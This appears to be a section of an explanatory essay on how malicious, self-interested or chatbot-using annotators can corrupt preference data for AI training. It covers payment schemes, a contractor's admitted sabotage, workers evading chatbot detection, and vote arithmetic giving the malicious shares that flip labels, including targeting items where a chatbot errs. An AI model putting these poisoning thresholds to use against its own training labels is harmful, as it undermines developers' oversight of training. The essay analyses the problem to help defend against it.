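The requester pays annotators according to how much their answers reveal about a colleague's. To measure this, the requester takes how often each pair of answers occurs, subtracts how often it would occur if the two people's answers were unrelated, and halves the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, the two pairs in which the annotators agree each occur 31.25% of the time, and the two in which they disagree each occur 18.75% of the time. If the answers were unrelated, each pair would occur 25% of the time. The four differences are 6.25 points each, so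 half their sum is again 12.5 points, or 0.125.

Schoenebeck and colleagues want truth-telling, whatever the adversaries do, to pay strictly more than ignoring the items and to come within a small error of the best possible pay. Their simplest scheme compares each annotator with one random colleague, who may be an adversary. With many annotators and items, the error is about 4α. Honest annotators in the example earn only 0.125, so truth-telling is guaranteed to pay more than ignoring the items only if α is below about 3%. If honest annotators are 90% accurate, they earn 0.32, and the limit rises to 8%.

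A more elaborate scheme uses a robust statistical method to estimate how an annotator's answers relate to everyone else's. Its error shrinks to zero as the numbers of annotators and items grow, but the proof applies only if at most 1/900 of annotators are malicious. A version based on the Dawid–Skene model allows at most 1/2,700. In NVIDIA's pool of 6,400 annotators, these limits would allow seven and two malicious annotators, respectively. Both limits come from the proof for the statistical method, and Schoenebeck and colleagues show that a better method would raise the first limit without any other change to the scheme. The model also assumes that every annotator judges every item, which would be far too expensive in a pool of that size.

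The guarantee is about what self-interested annotators earn, and it doesn't ensure that malicious ones earn less. An annotator who reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one, because reversed answers reveal just as much about a colleague's answers. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing malicious annotators for future work.

### Selfish and malicious participants

A similar mixture of motives arises when people share a computer system that nobody controls. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) designed a backup service whose members store one another's files. One intended group of users was 500 students in a dormitory, each of whom would like their own files backed up without giving up disk space for anyone else's.

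When everyone has a reason to cheat, it makes little sense to count every computer that breaks the rules as faulty and require a limit on the number of faults, as older theory did. Aiyer and colleagues therefore divide participants into three groups. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when doing so is against their own interest. Rational participants break the rules only if they gain by it. Byzantine participants may do anything, because they are broken or have other goals, such as harming the system or its users.

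The service works with any number of rational participants, provided that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine. For the dormitory, that is 166 students. The one-third limit comes from having to reach agreement without a coordinator, so it doesn't apply to annotation, but the division into groups does. A good payment scheme can make self-interested annotators behave like honest ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of malicious ones.

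The Byzantine group may also be larger than it first appears. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants don't collude, and they count anyone who does as Byzantine, so annotators who share gold questions to save time would count as malicious even if they only want the money.

Aiyer and colleagues justify their limit on Byzantine participants by assuming that a trusted authority decides who may join and gives each person a single identity, rather than deriving it from incentives. The argument from incentives therefore still relies on screening and identity checks, which bought accounts and false credentials can defeat.

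### What an annotator risks by lying

An annotator with a goal of their own will lie if the false answers are worth more to them than the pay they expect to lose. Under the peer-prediction scheme in the example, an annotator who reverses 1% of their answers, all about one company, loses 2% of their bonus, or $2 if the full bonus is $100. A competitor of the company would gladly pay that, and so would many people who dislike the company. To make the same lies cost $200, the requester would have to offer every annotator a $10,000 bonus.

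Even if the requester detected every lie, a dishonest annotator would lose only their pay, unless they also faced an outside penalty such as a lawsuit. Pay therefore can't deter people who value the damage more than the job. Schoenebeck and colleagues also think adversaries are unlikely to respond to money. A bonus may still influence someone who has a mild grudge and needs the income.

In practice, requesters can't always withhold pay for bad work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) studied whether people and language models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor answers, but they still had to pay all 41. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, though the sample was small.

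### Reasons for sabotage

At least one contractor claims to have sabotaged AI training deliberately. The contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told the news site 404 Media that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose and at other times chose at random without paying attention (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating responses too. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which repeats the interview, quotes them as adding that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

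This account comes from one anonymous interview, so we can't infer how common such people are. It also doesn't include the number of false answers. The contractor may be right about the effect of those answers. One person among 300 equally busy annotators supplies 0.3% of the labels, and false labels scattered across every topic do little visible harm at that level.

Saboteurs of this kind don't need to coordinate. If ten people independently decide to choose the worse response whenever they can recognise it, they vote the same way on those items.

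Others have joined for reasons besides pay, without any stated wish to damage the models. A journalist who wrote De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuk mensen Haha* (2025) applied to Outlier, Scale AI's platform, to investigate from the inside how chatbots arrive at their answers. A contributor to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff, horrified and fascinated by generative AI, applied to train models out of a "know-your-enemy impulse". Recruiters had contacted both first. Companies that recruit this widely will reach some people who dislike the product.

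Many annotators have reasons to be resentful. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Of the workers surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

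These figures measure grievances, not sabotage. If one in ten of the people who expected to lose their own jobs sabotaged their annotations, 3.6% of the pool would be malicious, but we don't know whether the true proportion is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Most people with misgivings may still do the work honestly. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists who take such jobs for the money despite their doubts.

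Poor conditions probably do more damage by causing honest mistakes than by provoking sabotage. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those given estimated completion times, more than half felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. If such conditions reduce honest annotators' accuracy from 75% to 65%, the share of malicious annotators that a majority vote can tolerate falls from 33% to 23%.

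We learn least about organised groups from interviews and surveys. People working for a government or a rival company would have little reason to admit it to a journalist or a union, so their absence from these accounts is not evidence that they are rare. Such a group could also be very small if its attack needs only a few hundred false labels.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Using a chatbot to do the work appears to be much more common than sabotage. Cox also spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said colleagues used it "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." According to an internal document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

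The companies do try to stop it. Another document tells reviewers to look for patterns such as repeated words and very fast work, and not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the annotator, who could then hide the signs. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, says its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used one.

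Workers interviewed by New Scientist in 2026 doubted that such measures could succeed. According to HuffPost Greece's report on the interviews, a worker called Alice said every company she had worked for had clear rules against chatbots. She avoided detection by telling the chatbot not to write in its usual style, and thought only the most careless people got caught. Another worker, Bob, used AI himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. He checked screenshots that a monitoring tool took at random moments, and sometimes found ChatGPT open in another tab. A third, Carol, first asked a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income, and later started using it for most of the work.

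None of the three said they wanted to harm the model. Alice and Carol may even have submitted better work than they would have produced alone.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowdworkers to write text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by chatbots. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, who may have run more studies or become better at spotting such answers. About a third of the 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey.

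The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed any chatbot use, not the share of annotators who used a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two studies of how many annotators did. Veselovsky and co-authors estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and Zhang and co-authors reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions.

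All these rates are for written answers. Choosing between two responses takes only a click, so fewer people may ask a chatbot. But comparing two long answers about medicine or law can take much longer than pasting them into a chatbot, and some projects require a written explanation. The rate for preference comparisons could be well below 30% or close to it.

### When 30% of annotators give the same answer

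Annotators who all paste the same chatbot's answer are all right or all wrong together.

Suppose a share c of a large panel pastes the same answer, a share ε is malicious, and everyone else is honest and right with probability p. On items where the chatbot is wrong, its users vote with the malicious annotators. The majority is right only if

(1 − ε − c)(2p − 1) > ε + c.

Solving for ε gives a limit of

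1 − 1/(2p) − c,

so every percentage point of chatbot users takes one percentage point off the malicious share that the vote can tolerate.

| Share who paste the chatbot's answer | Limit where the chatbot is wrong, p = 75% | Limit where the chatbot is wrong, p = 90% | Limit where the chatbot is right, p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 44% | 33% |
| 10% | 23% | 34% | 37% |
| 20% | 13% | 24% | 40% |
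| 30% | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| 40% | The chatbot's answer wins without attackers | 4% | 47% |

If 30 of 100 annotators use the chatbot, the chatbot is wrong, and the other 70 annotators are honest and 75% accurate, the right answer gets 52.5 votes on average and the wrong one gets 47.5. Replacing four of the honest annotators with malicious ones reverses the result, with 49.5 votes for the right answer and 50.5 for the wrong one. If nobody used the chatbot, it would take more than 33 malicious annotators out of 100 to reverse the result.

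If chatbot use were at 34%, the rate that participants on Prolific reported for open-ended questions, the chatbot's mistakes would win the vote without any malicious annotators. A lower rate could be enough if the chatbot's mistakes fall on items that people also find difficult. If honest annotators are only 60% accurate on those items, a bloc of 17% is enough.

Annotators who use the chatbot make an attack harder on items where it is right. If it is right on 90% of items, a vote with 30% chatbot users and 5% malicious annotators gives the right answer on those items and the wrong answer on the other 10%. With no chatbot users, the same 5% would hardly ever change the result of a large vote. Attackers can also ask the chatbot the questions themselves to learn where it is likely to be wrong, and save their false answers for those items.

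Small panels don't have such a sharp limit. If honest annotators are right 75% of the time, the majority of a three-person panel is wrong on 16% of items when everyone is honest. If 30% of the pool uses the chatbot, the majority is wrong on 46% of the items that the chatbot gets wrong, and adding 5% malicious annotators raises this to 52%.

The effect is weaker if annotators use different chatbots that make different mistakes. Suppose the 30% are split equally among three chatbots. The limit on malicious annotators is then 30% when one chatbot is wrong, 17% when two are, and 3% when all three are. A chatbot may also give two people different answers to the same question, which would weaken the effect further.

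If each comparison has only one label, a bloc of annotators can't outvote the others. If annotators are 75% accurate, replacing 30% of them with a chatbot that is 90% accurate would raise label accuracy to 79.5%. But the chatbot's mistakes may follow a pattern, such as preferring long answers, which a reward model would learn more easily than scattered human errors.

Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data can prevent model collapse, the severe deterioration that can occur when models train on AI-generated text. But in a vote, if only 10% of annotators answered for themselves and the rest pasted the same chatbot's answer, that answer would win on every item.

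### Rewarding the chatbot's users

Weighting annotators by reliability gives this bloc even more influence. Suppose the chatbot is right on 90% of items and honest annotators on 75%. The log-odds weights are then 2.20 for each chatbot user and 1.10 for each honest annotator. On items that the chatbot gets wrong, the wrong answer wins once chatbot users exceed 20% of the pool, compared with 33% in an unweighted vote. The weighting wrongly counts the chatbot users' answers as independent evidence, as it did with the colluders who were usually right.

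Peer prediction would also pay chatbot users more than honest annotators. If 30% of annotators use this chatbot, the simple scheme that compares each person with a random colleague pays a chatbot user about 0.29 on average and an honest annotator about 0.15. Annotators who want more money would have a reason to start using the same chatbot, and each one who did would increase the reward for using it.

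The requester can look for the bloc by giving popular chatbots the same comparisons and finding annotators whose answers match a chatbot's unusually often. Comparisons that an expert says the chatbot got wrong are the most useful, since careful annotators will often match it independently when it is right. If a group shares the chatbot's mistakes, the requester can count the group as one vote, as with suspected colluders.
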